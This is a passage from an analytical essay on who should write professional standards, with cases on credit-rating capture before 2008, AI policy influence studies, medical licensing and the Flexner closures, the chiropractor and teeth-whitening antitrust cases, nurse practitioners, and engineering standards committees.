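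Experts can also write bad rules if nobody yet knows what works. In the 1980s, ISO planned an elaborate set of standards for computer networks before engineers had tried them in practice, and many governments backed the plan. The standards lost to the simpler internet protocols of a rival body that approved designs only after seeing them run. Mueller and Yoo warn that premature AI standards could give an illusion of safety.

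Supporters of professional control concede that private standards are open to capture. Industry participants may understand the consequences of a technical choice much better than other participants, and can use that advantage to raise rivals' costs or put their own interests before the public's. Large companies also employ full-time standards staff, while charities struggle to attend the meetings. Under the usual definition of consensus, a committee could approve a standard even if civil society groups made up 15 per cent of its members and most of them objected.

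Mueller and Yoo answer that well-funded companies also dominate government rule-making, and that AI companies often have conflicting interests. A chip manufacturer and a model developer, for example, may want different rules. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, so that industry can't outvote everyone else. But this would give each group a veto, which could keep a bad rule in place just as IAPMO's two-thirds majority requirement can.

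Their case for industry and mixed committees doesn't transfer easily to a profession. Conflicting commercial interests may stop any one type of company from dominating such a committee. But assessors employed by rival companies may have the same training, and all could gain from a rule that requires more assessment.

### From contributing to deciding

Suppose one way of inspecting welds misses one crack in twenty, and another, which costs ten times as much, misses one in a hundred. Engineers are the right people to estimate those figures, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether the extra safety is worth the money. That decision also concerns the factory's owner, its customers and the people who live nearby.

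Mueller and Yoo recognise this difference. A test for bias in an AI system, for example, includes a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable, and they want people from outside the industry to take part in that judgement. Freidson had taken a stricter view in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), thirty years before his defence of professionalism. He argued that professionals should supply the technical information people need to decide according to their own values.

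Arrow gives another reason not to let experts alone decide how strict a standard should be. A doctor who offers anything less than the accepted "best" treatment, even to save the patient money, risks looking disloyal. An assessor who votes for a cheaper inspection may face the same suspicion. A committee of conscientious experts may therefore choose a standard that is too expensive, even if no one on it is seeking higher fees.

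Yet giving outsiders the final vote may not give them much control. Like Akerlof's buyers, they can't judge the quality of what they must accept or reject. If they approve everything, the experts have effectively made the decision, but if they are suspicious of everything, they will reject useful rules along with self-serving ones.

Outsiders can reduce this difficulty by paying for a second opinion, consulting a rival profession, or comparing results. A hospital board can see that one surgical method causes twice as many infections as another without understanding surgery. But dams fail too rarely for outsiders to compare inspection methods this way. Where disasters are rare, outsiders depend most on experts and are least able to tell when those experts are wrong or self-interested.

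## The view that paying clients control the profession

The engineer who inspects a dam often works for its owner, who can hire somebody else next time, so the engineer has reason to prefer a standard the owner will accept. People who hold the third view think that apparent self-government is usually client capture of this kind, because a profession often depends on a few clients for fees, for access to the things it examines or for its members' next jobs.

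The sociologist Terence Johnson described a version of this view in *Professions and Power* (1972). Doctors generally tell patients what they need, but a large company may be powerful enough to tell its accountants what it needs and how to provide it. Johnson called this arrangement patronage.

A common example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services. Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the mechanism in more detail, because Senate investigators obtained the rating agencies' internal e-mails. Rating analysts don't need a licence, so they are not a profession in the way that doctors are, but they did much the same job as auditors and inspectors. They judged their clients' products by methods their own firms had written, and the law relied on their ratings.

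### How banks gained influence over their raters

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. In the years before the crisis, investment banks pooled large numbers of home loans and sold securities that entitled the holders to a share of the borrowers' payments. The agencies usually gave the top rating, AAA, to the securities whose holders were paid first. The banks also pooled lower-rated securities from many such deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the safest slices of a CDO could also earn an AAA rating.

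American law made these ratings valuable. The capital a bank had to hold depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds could not buy anything below investment grade, the upper part of the scale. A mortgage security without a good rating therefore had far fewer potential buyers. Many buyers also found the securities too complicated to analyse themselves.

The company selling a security paid a credit rating agency to rate it. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies, compared this to one of the parties in court paying the judge's salary (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010). A bank that disliked one agency's rating could also take its next deal to another.

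The rating agencies wrote their own standards. Each had a mathematical model that estimated how many loans in a pool would default and how large a cushion against losses a security needed to earn a given rating. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a statute barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, from overseeing the substance of these models. Because the capital rules referred to ratings, an agency with a lenient model in effect relaxed those rules for every bank that held the securities, even though no regulator had changed them.

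A simplified example shows why an agency would hesitate to be strict. Suppose two agencies each rate 50 deals a year for $500,000 a deal. If one adopts a stricter model and the banks move half of its deals to the other, the stricter agency loses $12.5 million a year. If both tightened their models together, neither would lose deals to the other, because the banks would have no more lenient agency to switch to.

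The number of clients matters too. If one bank brings 25 of an agency's 50 deals, an analyst who refuses a single deal puts all 25 fees at risk. If the 50 deals came from 50 unrelated clients, the same refusal would risk only one fee. The losses from a lenient rating fall on investors, often years later. According to Levin, American law at the time did not allow investors to sue the agencies, even over reckless ratings.

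### What the investigators found

The three main agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from rating complex securities. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. By the time of Levin's hearing in April 2010, the agencies had downgraded to junk 93 per cent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91 per cent of those issued in 2007. Historically, the expected loss on an AAA investment was less than 0.05 per cent.

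In some of the e-mails, employees linked the leniency to fear of losing business. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of a ratings model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Investigators also found that some bankers substituted worse assets at the last minute or pushed to have an analyst taken off their deals. When UBS asked for ratings on a CDO in early 2007, its banker would not cooperate with the analysts, and one analyst wrote that the deal was unlikely to perform. S&P and Moody's still rated the CDO's top four slices AAA in April, then downgraded the CDO six months later.

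The agencies' handling of their own improved models is stronger evidence. In July 2006 S&P introduced a model that projected much higher defaults on risky mortgages and required 40 per cent more protection against losses for subprime securities rated BBB. It used this model for new deals but did not retest the securities it had already rated. Moody's did the same after strengthening its model. S&P had also revised its CDO model in summer 2005 but held it back for more than a year. Levin concluded from the e-mails that S&P expected the new model to force downgrades, disrupt the CDO market and reduce its profits.

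The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, called the three credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Its list of causes included pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the drive for market share, but also flawed computer models, too few staff and a lack of meaningful public oversight.

Those other causes raise the possibility that the agencies were mostly mistaken. They had little time and little data on how the newer kinds of mortgage would perform. The SEC examined the agencies in 2008 and found that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, according to Investment Executive's *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies disclosure to investors*. Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reported that CDO staffing at two agencies had not kept up with the number of deals. In *Written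 Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes.

Ignorance might well explain a bad rating on an unfamiliar kind of loan, but it does much less to explain why an agency would decline to recheck its old ratings with a model it considered better. Weak oversight and client pressure are compatible explanations, since a supervisor with power over the models might have given the agencies a reason to resist that pressure.

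Other evidence against the banks is weaker than it first appears. A Merrill Lynch banker accepted a new fee schedule on the assumption that Moody's would work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". But Levin added that Moody's had told Merrill, in a longer version of the e-mail, that its analysis was independent of the fees. The exchange shows that a client tried to buy influence, but not whether it succeeded.

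Investors, like the banks, wanted high ratings. Levin thought retesting the old securities would have made issuers angry and investors even angrier, because the investors already owned them. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the rules on investment-grade holdings encouraged both investors and banks to seek top ratings. A pension fund manager who needs the AAA label to buy a high-yielding security may not look closely at how the agency arrived at it. Changing who pays the assessor would therefore remove only part of the pressure for high ratings.

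Payment by clients doesn't always produce this result, either. Companies were already paying for their own ratings in 1995, when a journalist wrote that a corporate treasurer would rank the rating agencies somewhere between a trip to the dentist and a tax audit. A company that issues a bond every few years can't threaten an agency with the loss of much business, but an investment bank that regularly brings in mortgage deals can.

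### Studies of influence over AI policy

Two studies look for similar pressures in artificial intelligence, where the rules are still new. Both mainly concern companies' influence on governments, which is capture by firms, so they are only partly relevant to client capture.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about the regulation of general-purpose AI in the United States. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four interviewees from Europe. They found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and said which mattered most at the time.

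| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, measures and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, give evidence | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who in turn influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
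| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or offer favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of regulators or standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with similar submissions | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Several of these channels would also work on an assessor. The UBS banker who would not cooperate with the analysts was managing information. Agenda-setting includes choosing how to measure whether a system is fair or safe, and an assessor who adopts the client's measure may reach the answer the client wants without feeling any pressure. The interviewees also worried about private bodies that do regulators' work. Some thought that AI auditors might lack independence or grow close to the companies they meet at conferences, and that companies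 could dominate standards committees because they can afford to send more people. AI evaluators who rely on developers for money or access face the same threat to their independence.

The counts in the table measure how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how well it works. The interviewees also had professional reasons to think about corporate influence, and no developer was among them to disagree. Even so, most did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that they had. The results describe early 2024, when neither the United States nor the European Union was yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

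In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, sponsoring research and setting standards through industry consortia. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and counted 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and research, and attempts to evade existing laws.

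The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that experts had shared in a private forum and had deliberately limited to stories about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The researchers started with 24,629 search results, kept the Reuters stories with words such as "openai" or "antitrust" in the title, picked out 181 that looked relevant and sampled from those. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones.

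So the frequency of a mechanism depends heavily on who picked the articles, and also on who read them. Two members of the team coded each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then settled their differences by discussion, which can correct mistakes but leaves much to the judgement of one small group.

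A sample like this can show that reporters have described a tactic, and the list is useful to anyone who wants to know what to look for. It can't show how often companies use the tactic or whether it changes any rules, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Some of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. For instance, a company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule without influencing the rule itself. Neither of the two mechanisms that involve setting standards was among the ten most frequent, but this is weak evidence of how common they are, because reporters seldom cover committee meetings on technical standards.

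### Strict rules or lenient ones

The first view and the third predict different standards. A profession that serves itself should want long training, elaborate procedures and frequent reassessment, whereas one controlled by its clients should accept short procedures, loose definitions and generous pass marks. Stigler's evidence on vets and livestock farmers is consistent with client control.

Wei and colleagues' interviews with AI experts suggest the same thing. Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars. But these were predictions about what companies wanted, made before there were many rules to examine.

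Clients do not always want leniency. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. A lenient rule may also be sensible, if the stricter alternative would have cost a lot and prevented little harm.

Both groups can also get what they want. Suppose a safety assessment costs a manufacturer $200,000, and one product in ten fails, causing delays that cost $10 million. The manufacturer's expected cost per assessment is $1.2 million, the fee plus a tenth of $10 million. The assessors propose a new standard that doubles the work and the fee but is written so loosely that only one product in twenty fails. The expected cost falls to $900,000. The assessors earn twice as much and the manufacturer saves $300,000, but the public is less safe because the longer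 assessments catch fewer dangerous products.

In such a bargain, a strict credential keeps out newcomers, and those who hold it issue lenient findings to avoid upsetting their clients. The credit rating market looked much like this. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that, by some accounts, the three main agencies issued about 98 per cent of ratings and collected 90 per cent of the revenue. All three had official recognition, though this was probably not the only reason for their dominance, since investors also prefer names they know. The agencies faced little threat from newcomers, yet they gave AAA ratings to thousands of securities that turned to junk.

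This complicates Freidson's argument that shelter from competition lets professionals refuse their clients. The agencies were sheltered from outside competitors but not from each other, and a bank needed only one rival agency to make its threat believable. Professionals might be better able to refuse clients if they all had to apply the same minimum standard, because a client would then gain nothing by switching. This favours professional control, provided that clients don't also influence the minimum.

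The mixed case also makes capture harder to spot. The system looked demanding to anyone who judged the raters by their fees, their mathematics or the difficulty of entering the business. The ratings themselves were lenient, but this became obvious only when borrowers stopped paying. A high pass rate doesn't prove leniency, since the products may be good. Better evidence comes from comparing the findings with what happened later, or from having the same product assessed by people who could lose the client and by people who could not.

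## Medicine: whether entry rules written by practitioners improve care

Medicine is mainly a test of the first two views, because patients can't threaten a surgeon with lost business as an investment bank could threaten a rating agency. Friedman thought entry rules protected doctors, while Arrow thought they protected patients. Neither compared patients' health before and after the rules changed. Economists have since done so, using death records from the early twentieth century, when nearly half of American medical schools disappeared.

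### The closing of the medical schools

In 1900 the United States had 160 medical schools, more than the rest of the world combined, according to *Medical Education in the United States* (1918), an editorial from the AMA's own journal. Most depended on students' fees, and some paid recruiters a commission for each student. The AMA set up its Council on Medical Education in 1904 to raise standards. The council inspected every school and marked it out of 100. *The Chicago Conference on Medical Education* (1907) reported that only 81 of the 160 scored above the pass mark of 70, and 32 scored below 50.

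The inspectors looked mostly at how a school taught. They scored it on its laboratories, hospital, library and full-time staff, and on whether its owners ran it for profit. They also counted how many graduates failed state licensing examinations, which is closer to an outcome, but the council's chairman, Arthur Bevan, didn't trust that measure alone. He argued that a short cramming course could get a student through a written examination even if the student knew nothing of laboratory or hospital work. That was a fair reason to use a method standard, but the standard also gave the council a say over every detail of a school.

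Bevan wanted state boards to require enough schooling to enter a university, followed by a year of science and a modern language. Medical students would then spend two years mainly in laboratories and two in clinics and hospitals. For every 100 final-year students, a school would need a hospital with an average of 200 patients a day. State boards would refuse to recognise night schools. Bevan acknowledged that this education cost more than student fees would cover, so schools would need donors or public money. The council could only advise, because the legal power belonged to the state boards.

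In 1908 the council asked the Carnegie Foundation, an educational charity, to survey the schools. According to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, the council wanted to promote its own reforms. The foundation sent Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical training, who visited 155 schools. At one Chicago night school he found the microscopes locked away, a single decaying corpse in the dissecting room and two patients in the "hospital".

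Flexner published his findings as *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), usually called the Flexner Report. He recommended closing all but 28 American schools, according to Schmick (2022), in *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution*. In the introduction to the report, the foundation's president, Henry Pritchett, called for fewer and better doctors, and complained that the United States had four or five times as many per head as Germany. Some people defended the weak schools because they gave poor boys a chance to become doctors, but Pritchett replied that this was really a defence of bad medical schools.

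| | 1904 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical schools | 162 | 90 |
| Schools requiring any college work for entry | 4 | 83 |
| Students | 28,142 | 13,630 |
| Graduates in the year | 5,747 | 2,670 |

These figures, from the 1918 editorial, fit both Friedman's view and Arrow's, since on either view stricter rules would produce fewer and better-educated doctors. According to the editorial, the fall in graduates did no serious harm because the country still had one doctor for every 739 people, compared with one for every 1,500 to 2,500 in Europe.

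Historians disagree about how much the Flexner Report contributed to the closures. National History Day's *Public Reaction* quotes figures from E. Richard Brown's *Rockefeller Medicine Men* (1979), which put the number of medical schools at 166 in 1904, 133 in 1910 and 104 in 1915. By those figures, just over half of the decline had happened by 1910, the year of the report. Schmotzer's *Abraham Flexner and the reform of American medical education to 1915* (1979) found little sign that the report changed anything. He argued that advances in medical science had started the reform and that the AMA had sustained it, using Flexner for publicity. Laboratories had also made teaching more expensive, so some schools that depended on fees would probably have failed under any rules.

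Flexner had no medical practice to protect, so his agreement with the doctors would count in their favour, and he was plainly appalled by what he saw. However, the doctors' council had asked for the survey, and the foundation checked his facts against the AMA's inspection records. His report supports the claim that many schools were very bad, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider would independently have chosen the same standard.

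### The Black medical schools

Of the seven medical schools for Black students open in 1910, Flexner recommended keeping only Howard, in Washington, and Meharry, in Nashville. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his description of the other five as "in no position to make any contribution of value". All five had closed by 1923. Black students had few alternatives, because most other schools would not admit them. According to Hoptown Chronicle's *Only 1.6% of US doctors were Black in 1906*, 29 per cent of the Black physicians then practising in the South had attended schools that closed within a few years.

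Flexner's recommendation also reflected a narrow view of Black doctors' role. A passage in Washington University School of Medicine's *1910* shows that he supported training them partly because tuberculosis and hookworm spread from Black people to their white neighbours. He wanted them to work largely on hygiene. *Revisiting black medical school extinctions in the Flexner era* (2012) traces this limited role back to the Black schools.

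The Black medical schools were in trouble before Flexner's visit. *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) lists poor funding, students' poverty and segregation among the causes. Enrolment started to fall in 1906, after the Association of American Medical Colleges began to require a high-school diploma. The requirement didn't mention race, but Southern states gave Black children far fewer chances to attend high school. Campbell and colleagues still consider the Flexner Report a turning point, because several Black schools had been growing in the decade before it.

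Campbell and colleagues estimate that the five schools would have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more doctors by 2019 if they had survived and expanded. The lower figure assumes that each school's graduating class would have grown by 0.9 students a year, up to a maximum of 100. But 0.9 was the growth of Howard and Meharry combined, and at half that rate for each school, the total would be roughly 15,000. The projection also assumes that Knoxville Medical College, which produced 26 graduates in ten years, would eventually have reached about 100 a year. Campbell and colleagues estimate that if only the two schools still operating in 1912 had survived, the total would have been between 10,587 and 13,403.

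Even the smallest of these numbers is a large loss, and better training didn't require it. A school could meet the new standard if somebody paid for laboratories and a hospital, so donors decided which schools could meet it. According to the 1918 editorial, more than 20 medical schools had received gifts of millions of dollars.

### What happened to patients

Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, studied how the closures affected death rates. Most doctors settled fairly near where they had trained, so a closure reduced the supply of new doctors mainly in the surrounding region. The researchers measured each American county's exposure to closures by how many graduates the closing schools had produced, how far away those schools were and when they shut. They then compared how more and less exposed counties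 changed between 1900 and 1930.

Medical school closures within 300 miles reduced the number of physicians per head by 4 per cent, even though some doctors moved in and others delayed retirement. Infant mortality fell by 8 per cent and mortality among everyone else by 4 per cent, whereas deaths should have risen if the closing schools had trained useful doctors. Clay and colleagues suggest that having fewer doctors may have been better than having badly trained ones.

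The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, looked at closures within 200 miles and estimated a 4.2 per cent fall in infant mortality, about half the later figure. Places near the closing schools may also have improved their water or milk supplies at about the same time, and the effect of those improvements would be hard to separate from that of the closures. A county's average also can't show whether its Black residents gained as much as its white ones.

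Still, Friedman's chapter lacks this comparison, which goes against his claim that licensing made care worse. Deaths fell even though some patients may have turned to less trained carers, as he expected; the 2023 version found faster growth in practical nurses, who had less training than professional nurses. The AMA could have been right about the schools even if it wanted higher incomes.

Licensing of midwives provides a second test. States and cities introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, so *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) could compare places that had just begun to license midwives with places that had not. Requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent and may have slightly reduced deaths among infants. Anderson and colleagues called this the strongest evidence to date that licensing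 can improve consumers' health. The finding supports having a standard for midwives, but it is not evidence on whether midwives should write it.

A licence can also open a market. Kiser, who studied births from 1989 to 2021, found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when American states began to license midwives without nursing degrees. She found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Low-risk pregnancies accounted for much of the increase, so these results might not hold for riskier births.

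### The boycott of chiropractors

The AMA's rule against chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine, restricted whom doctors could work with, whereas the medical school standards measured something about training. Under Principle 3 of the AMA's code of ethics, physicians should not associate professionally with people whose methods lacked a scientific basis, and the AMA classed chiropractors as an unscientific cult. A physician who referred a patient to one could therefore be accused of unethical conduct. *Chiropractic's Fight for Survival* (Agocs, 2011) describes the rule as part of an AMA plan to contain and eliminate chiropractic, a plan that the full record of a lawsuit eventually exposed.

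Chester Wilk and several other chiropractors brought that suit, *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n*, in 1976 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The defendants included the AMA and the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals. Hospitals relied on the commission's approval, so its rules on who could join the medical staff could keep chiropractors out of hospitals across the country. The chiropractors argued that the boycott continued in this way until 1983, three years after the AMA dropped Principle 3. But in 1987 the trial judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, did not hold the commission liable.

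A jury sided with the AMA at the first trial, but an appeal court ordered a second and set out what became known as the patient-care defence. The AMA could defend the boycott if it showed that it was genuinely concerned about scientific care, that this concern was reasonable and was its main motive, and that it couldn't have achieved its aim while restricting competition less.

Judge Susan Getzendanner heard the second trial without a jury. She accepted that the AMA's concern for patients was sincere and had been its main motive, but she was not persuaded that it had been reasonable throughout the boycott. She also found that the AMA had not shown that it needed a boycott, since it had changed Americans' behaviour on other health matters through publicity campaigns. Bionity quotes her finding of "no proof" that a similar campaign would have been less effective against chiropractic. The appeal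 court upheld her decision in 1990.

The judge found that the plaintiffs seemed to treat patients ad hoc and not by any scientific method, and she did not rule that chiropractic worked. The AMA may well have been right about many of the chiropractors' claims. As the appeal court noted in *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n*, the AMA's delegates reluctantly accepted in 1979 that some chiropractic treatment had therapeutic value, but they did not call it scientific. A ban on professional contact made it harder to find out which treatments worked, because physicians could not easily send patients to chiropractors and compare the results.

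Wilk is therefore close to the capture without bad faith that Kwak describes. The court largely accepted that the doctors were sincere but asked them to justify the restriction. Asking for a justification is more practical than Carpenter and Moss's test of intent, at least for a rule that excludes a rival. Even a profession that sincerely wants to protect the public should be able to explain why warning people would not have been enough.

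### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 spas and salons offered the same service for less, and dentists complained to the state's dental board, according to ABMP's *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) records that few complaints warned of harm to customers and most were mainly about the low prices.

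Dentists elected six of the dental board's eight members from their own ranks, hygienists elected one, and the governor appointed a consumer. Mintz (2015) reports that the board sent 47 official letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. The dentists on the board decided that it did, extending their profession's jurisdiction without asking the legislature.

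The FTC charged the board with breaking antitrust law. The board replied that it was a state agency, and federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state's own decisions. The Court rejected this defence six to three. The ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* explains that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly expressed the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises how the board carries it out.

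Active supervision requires someone who doesn't work in the market to review the substance of the board's decision and have the power to veto or change it. A right to step in is not enough. The Court left the other details to the states, so a state can still fill a board with dentists if an official who is not a dentist takes responsibility for their decisions.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Congress had not applied antitrust law to state agencies and that the board was a state agency, which was "the end of the matter" (quoted in Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine*). The majority answered that North Carolina's officials might not even have known that the board had decided teeth whitening was dentistry. The majority has the better argument on this point, because a legislature that leaves a decision to a profession has not approved that decision if nobody in government knows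 about it.

Supervision will achieve less where the official can't judge a rule, such as one on anaesthesia. Teeth whitening was an easy case because a layperson could see that the complaints were about prices.

### Nurse practitioners

The present dispute over nurse practitioners is harder to judge. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat many conditions. Some American states require them to work under a physician's supervision, while others grant them "full practice authority", which lets them work alone. The AMA campaigns to keep the supervision requirement.

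The best evidence for these rules comes from a study of Veterans Health Administration emergency departments by the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen. Patients were more likely to see a nurse practitioner on some days than others because of who was on duty, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar patients. Patients treated by nurse practitioners alone stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days than those treated by physicians, according to O'Reilly's AMA news report, *3-year study of NPs in the ED*.

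Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, but their lower pay did not offset the other spending they added. The American Medical Association's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* reports that Chan and Chen estimated this spending at $197 million a year if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of emergency patients, for a net cost of $129 million after savings on salaries. The AMA has an obvious interest in these results, but it didn't write the study, which appeared in the *American Economic Review*.

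The study supports the AMA's case for supervision less than it first appears to. Chan and Chen also found large differences within each profession. In random pairs of one nurse practitioner and one physician, the nurse practitioner would do better 38 per cent of the time. A rule based on the credential would therefore restrict many good practitioners and let through some poor ones. The results also come from emergency medicine, where a physician's longer training may be especially valuable because practitioners must make quick decisions about unfamiliar patients.

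Studies of state laws are more favourable to nurse practitioner independence. Markowitz and Smith found no increase in malpractice payouts or disciplinary reports against nurse practitioners after states let them practise independently, and payouts against physicians may have fallen. Most harmed patients never sue, so this measure could miss a moderate decline in quality. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn 2025) found that patients with several chronic conditions shifted towards nurse practitioners and that diagnoses of common chronic diseases rose. The rise in diagnoses could mean that people who had gone without care were now being seen. The Cato Institute, which campaigns against licensing, cites a 2025 study in which independence improved access to outpatient care and helped some patients avoid hospital.

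These findings can all be true. Chan and Chen compared a nurse practitioner with a physician who was available to take the same patient. State laws also affect people who would otherwise wait weeks or see nobody. Friedman made this point with his example of the lawyers who wanted only Cadillacs. Requiring physicians may improve care in a well-staffed emergency department but leave people without care in a town that has no doctor.

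### Where stricter entry was worth its cost

Entry rules did the most good where untrained practitioners were dangerous and patients couldn't recognise them. Unlicensed midwives and graduates of medical schools without working laboratories fit that description, and deaths fell when the rules tightened. Both sets of rules resemble the minimum standard in Leland's model. By contrast, the ban on dealing with chiropractors and the letters to teeth whiteners protected existing professions from rivals, and neither profession showed that patients needed the restriction.

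Most licensing falls between these extremes. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) examines occupations that some states license more than others. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. It also made consumers willing to pay more, presumably because they expected better work, and this offset 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Higher wages covered only 60 per cent of what workers spent on the extra training.

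On average, licensing reduced an occupation's surplus, the total benefit to its workers and consumers, by 12 per cent. If the surplus were $100 million a year, workers would lose about $8.4 million and consumers about $3.6 million. Workers lose on average, even though their own occupation supports the rules, because the average includes everyone who must pay for the training. Members who qualified before the rule get the higher wages without that cost.

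These results provide little evidence about doctors, whom every state licenses. In the published version, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), the effects look more favourable for occupations that more states license. That would make sense if states tend to agree on licensing where it does the most good. The estimate also depends on what buyers will pay, so it could miss harm that they don't notice or that falls on other people.

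Caps on training places are much harder to defend as a guarantee of quality than examinations, because caps also turn away people who could do the work. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) argues that caps on medical school seats and hospital training posts still ration entry, especially to the best-paid specialties, and produce high returns for those who get in. Between 1980 and 2025 the American population grew by 50 per cent but first-year medical school places by only 34 per cent, according to Becker's *Who controls the flow of physicians into medicine?* The profession didn't impose all these limits, since Congress restricts how many training posts Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, will pay for.

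## Engineering: whether fair committee procedure prevents abuse

It was easy to see that North Carolina's dentists were worried about cheap competition, but few people outside engineering could judge a rule on where to mount a boiler's safety device. Engineering societies have therefore relied on fair procedure. They expect a standard to be sound if everyone with a stake can take part, no group holds too many seats and the losers can appeal. Yet in two cases that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, companies used respected standards bodies against competitors without breaking those bodies' rules.

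### The boiler code

Steam boilers exploded regularly in nineteenth-century America, and in 1905 an explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote rules for boilers two years later. Other states followed with different rules, which caused problems for manufacturers that sold across state lines. ASME set up a committee in 1911 and published its first boiler code in 1915. The code covered how to calculate a safe pressure from the thickness and strength of the plates, and included rules for materials and safety valves.

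Manufacturers wanted a single boiler code partly for their own convenience, but factory workers needed it more, because they hadn't chosen the boilers in their workplaces and couldn't judge whether those boilers were safe. By the early 1980s, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

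Explosions became much rarer in the decades after 1915, even though boilers came to run at higher pressures. This is good evidence that boilers became safer, but weaker evidence that the code was the reason, because welding replaced riveting over the same period and electric motors replaced many small steam engines. Insurers also inspected the boilers they covered, and unlike the credit rating agencies, they had to pay if a boiler they had passed exploded. The code did give inspectors something definite to check, but a comparison of states that adopted it early with states that adopted it late, like the one Anderson and colleagues made for midwives, would be more convincing evidence of its effect.

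### Balance, consensus and appeals

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards, but writes none itself. It approves their documents as American National Standards if the organisations follow its procedural rules, the Essential Requirements. These rules require that anyone directly and materially affected by a standard be able to take part.

To keep the voting committee balanced, the developer sorts its members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. No category should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, and none should hold a majority on committees that write other standards.

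Consensus means substantial agreement, which is more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Developers commonly require two-thirds of the votes cast. The committee must also consider every objection and try to resolve it. People who think the committee broke these rules can appeal, first to the developer and then to ANSI, but ANSI won't decide whether the standard is technically right.

Under the one-third limit and the two-thirds vote, producers could not block a proposal by themselves. On a committee of 24, they could hold at most eight seats. If all eight opposed a proposal and everyone else supported it, it would get 16 votes, exactly two-thirds, and pass, but one more opposing vote would block it.

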